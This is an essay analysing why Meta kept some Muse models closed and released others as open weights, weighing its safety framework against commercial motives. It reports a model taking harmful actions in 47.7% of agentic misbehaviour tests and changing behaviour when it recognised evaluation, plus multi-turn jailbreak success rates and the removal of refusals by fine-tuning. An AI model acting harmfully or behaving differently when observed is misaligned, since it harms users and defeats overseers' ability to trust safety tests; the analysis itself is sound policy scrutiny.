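The framework may not have formally applied to Llama 4, since the models did not clearly match the most advanced ones. Axios' *Scoop*, an April 2026 report on Meta's plans for its next models, said the Llama 4 family had fallen significantly behind. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, critics also alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated the training data, which would mean the models were weaker than their scores suggested. Publishing Llama 4 was therefore an easy decision, and it is little evidence of what Meta would do with a dangerous model.

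In his July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg cited the new safety risks of superintelligence as a reason for closing models, but he did not explain what findings would lead Meta to hold one back. Meta's commercial position was changing at the same time. In June it had spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer and begun hiring researchers on very large pay packages.

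### The safety case for closing Muse Spark

Muse Spark was the first model from Wang's laboratory. Meta launched it in its Meta AI assistant on 8 April 2026, a day after replacing the 2025 framework, and kept the weights private. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, explains the decision in detail.

Meta rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. The model did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The company also found direct evidence of skills that could help someone acquire, produce or release a harmful agent. Meta did not show that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to a threat scenario, but it could not rule this out, and it cautiously treated that uncertainty as enough for a high rating.

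Meta rated Muse Spark's cyberattack risk as moderate or lower. The model solved 65.4% of CyBench's capture-the-flag challenges on the first attempt, whereas Anthropic had reported 93.0% for its Opus 4.6 on nearly the same set. With that first-attempt rate, Muse Spark would probably pass Meta's 75% mark within ten attempts, so the moderate rating must have depended on harder tests. Muse Spark scored zero on one of these, which was built around ten attack scenarios.

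Meta gave the same rating for loss of control, although the results were less reassuring. In a test that gives AI agents a chance to misbehave, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never did. Muse Spark's rate was just below the April framework's example limit for such tests. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being evaluated more often than any other model it had examined. Meta's follow-up found that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities.

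To bring the biological risk down to moderate or lower, Meta trained Muse Spark to refuse harmful requests, built systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitored users' activity over long periods. The last two work only if Meta runs the service. The model's 98% refusal rate on the BioTIER benchmark was measured on the deployed product, so it does not show how the weights alone would behave. Muse Spark was also easier to manipulate in a long conversation than some rivals. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns got prohibited content 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Opus 4.6.

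The April framework requires testers to retrain a model for dangerous purposes before an open release. Meta's testers did not do this because they assumed "a user without access to model weights". They did use a version without alignment training to estimate the model's underlying abilities. Someone who removed the refusals from a downloaded copy might get something close to that version, but further training on biology could make the copy more capable. Meta also put off its full assessment of new kinds of biological weapon until a later deployment required it. The report therefore could not have justified publishing the weights, and Meta did not use it for that.

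One set of results complicates the safety case. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on tasks that usually hold back someone trying to make or use a weapon:

| Task area | Muse Spark | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

An open model already outperformed Muse Spark on the biological tasks and matched it on the operational ones. The 2025 framework compares a model with existing AI models, so Meta might have argued that Muse Spark added little and belonged at the moderate level. Meta still rated it high, which is some evidence that it did not lower its rating because of rivals' releases. The open model's results also mean that withholding Muse Spark's weights probably denied attackers less capability than the rating suggests, at least in biology.

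Wang later gave biological risk as the reason for the closed release. According to telecomlive.in's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*, he told Bloomberg that early in training the model "triggered some high risk areas", particularly biology, and that rival labs were running into the same problem.

This is the closest Meta has come to publishing a case in which its framework stopped an open release. The facts are consistent with that explanation, since Meta rated the model high risk and reduced the risk partly with safeguards that cannot be included in a download. But neither the report nor Wang's quoted remarks describe Meta considering an open release, testing for it and rejecting it. The policy's influence on the decision is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

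Both the old and new versions of Meta's rule for high-risk models allowed a closed release of Muse Spark and made an open one hard to defend. Meta softened the rule a day before launching the model, which might look suspicious, but the launch did not require the change.

### The commercial case for closing it

Meta also had business reasons to keep Muse Spark private. Axios reported shortly before the launch that the company planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually, after holding back some proprietary pieces and checking that the open versions did not add new levels of safety risk. Wang had indicated that some of the largest models would stay proprietary. Axios interpreted the plan as a hedge that would let Meta release enough openly to win over developers while keeping the advantage its biggest models gave it.

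Meta had presented the closure as temporary, but The Next Web (2026) thought the more candid explanation was that open models give away technical advances while a company is trying to catch up. Meta did have advances to protect, having rebuilt its training methods over nine months. Fortune reported that Meta said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Publishing the weights would not reveal those training methods, but it would show rivals the model's architecture and give them a strong model to build on.

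Meta had two good reasons to keep Muse Spark closed, and either would have been enough, so the decision is not evidence of which one mattered more. Wang's safety explanation is credible because the report supports it, but a company with both reasons has an obvious incentive to talk about the one that reflects better on it.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 3 June, covered a variant that again counted as high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta judged the existing safeguards adequate and released the variant within Meta AI. By July, Meta could not rule out high risk in cybersecurity before safeguards either, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. Three months later, it published the weights of a model two versions after the original.

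### A small open model and an undecided one

Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, which remained private. It released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and modification with few conditions. Fortune (2026) suggested that the renewed interest in open source might be an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta also wanted to reassure investors.

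Glimmer was a fairly safe model to release openly. A small model usually knows much less than the large one it was distilled from, and the April framework might not have covered Glimmer unless Meta expected Glimmer to match a model it had judged dangerous. Distillation also gives the developer some control over what the smaller model learns, because the developer can leave out answers on dangerous subjects. Others soon distributed the model too. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and fine-tuning models, posted a copy on Hugging Face, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, with instructions for using it on an ordinary computer.

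On 2 September Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to publish its weights. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Wang called 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any current Chinese model.

If Wang was right about the Chinese models, Meta had a safety reason to treat the two versions differently. The strongest open models came from China, so publishing 1.3 would have given everyone abilities that no open model had, whereas 1.2 was closer to what people could already download. Launching a model first and deciding about its weights later also fits the framework, which sets extra tests for an open release. But Meta also had a commercial reason to make the same choice, because 1.3 was the model it could charge most for.

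European law probably did not determine which models Meta opened. The EU's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation duties, and Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, presented Meta's strategy as fitting that exemption. But the exemption does not apply to models that the law classes as a systemic risk, and Constantin expected a frontier release to be classed that way. The exemption may have made Glimmer slightly more attractive to publish, but it offered little reason to open a model the size of Muse Spark.

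### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October, is version 1.2 with additional safety training. According to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's PyTorch team, the training makes the model harder to misuse when it runs without the filters used in Meta's products. Lambert thought it unlikely that the training had damaged the model, and estimated that it lowered the model's score on an independent index of general ability by about one point. Some observers had suspected damage because the model scored below the newer version 1.3.

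Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". The model card recommends running the model as part of a larger system with extra guardrails, but only honest users will add them.

Meta released the weights before the full evaluation report, so outsiders can use the report only to judge a decision that nobody can reverse. The report on the original Muse Spark was also late, dated twenty days after launch, but this did little harm because Meta could still change or withdraw the model.

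On the day of the release, the PyTorch team announced that its training software supported fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open. Developers need such software to adapt the model to a company's code, but an attacker can also use it to train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Meta has not explained why it could publish a version of Muse Spark in October after Wang had cited biological risk as the reason for keeping the first one closed. The later version is unlikely to know much less biology, unless Meta removed such material from its training data, and the announcement mentions only extra safety training. There are at least four possible explanations:

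- **Better safeguards.** The new training may have survived Meta's attempts to undo it. That would be an important result, because no published method of this kind has held up for long, and Meta would have every reason to publicise it.
- **Stronger rivals.** By October people could already download better models. Lambert placed Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2 but behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which had come out in July and August. Meta may have judged that its own release added little risk.
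- **Different rules.** Meta cited a new framework in October, whose thresholds may differ from those it used in April.
- **Lower commercial value.** Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September and Muse Wonder three days before the open release, so version 1.2 was no longer its best product.

The second and fourth explanations seem the most likely because they need no technical breakthrough. However, Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April even though an open model already matched or beat it on two of Meta's three groups of weapons-related tasks, which counts against the second explanation. If rivals' models were the reason in October, Meta had started to give them more weight by then.

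Independent tests could help settle this. The index Lambert used measures general ability, so it is weak evidence of what a model can do with weapons or hacking. His ranking puts Muse Spark Open between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it might also fall between them on the simulated network attack that government testers ran. That is a rough guess, because models of similar general ability can differ a lot at hacking. A useful test would train the refusals out of a copy of Muse Spark Open and compare it with the open models available in October.

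### What the licence restricts

The licence for Muse Spark Open is stricter than Glimmer's. Lambert listed its main conditions:

- products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse";
- companies that deploy it and earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate agreement with Meta;
- users must accept a policy on acceptable use;
- the same terms cover the model's outputs and any models that people derive from it.

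Companies may use the model for internal research and applications. The acceptable-use policy is the only licence condition that concerns safety, and it can only deter people who worry about a lawsuit. Lambert expected many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. The revenue limit mainly protects Meta from cloud companies that would otherwise sell access to its model without paying, so the licence is better evidence of commercial motives than of concern about misuse.

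Wang's hopes for the release were also mostly about influence. Kitson reported that Wang expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants it to stay centred in the United States. He also expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and sees foreign adoption of its core principles as good. This fits Zuckerberg's aim of making American models the world's standard.

### Muse Wonder and the rule Meta seems to follow

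Muse Wonder, released three days before Muse Spark Open, is the clearest example of a model Meta now keeps closed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces it and a larger variant as the company's most capable models, built on larger base models than Muse Spark. Customers can use them through Meta's API and its coding product, Muse Code. At launch, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Days later, Wang said Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

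A few weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had criticised rivals for training more advanced models without releasing them, calling this "quite dangerous". The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* also quotes him as saying that not everything Meta does is open source. The two positions are compatible because Meta sells access to Muse Wonder, but the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell are acceptable by the same standard.

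Wang's rule also differs from the framework because it depends on how a model ranks among Meta's own models, not on how dangerous the model is. For now the two usually agree, since a company's best model is normally also its most dangerous. But Wang's rule would keep a harmless best model closed even though the framework would permit its release, and it would make a dangerous second-best model a candidate for publication even though the framework should block it.

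The second case will become more common as models improve. Once Meta's best model is well past the high-risk threshold, the one before it may be past it too, and keeping only the best one closed will no longer prevent a dangerous release. Muse Spark Open may already be such a model. Meta could not rule out that its predecessor, version 1.1, was high risk in biology or hacking before safeguards, and has since launched two stronger models. Whether the framework or the ranking decided Muse Spark Open's release depends on what Meta found when it tried to retrain the model.
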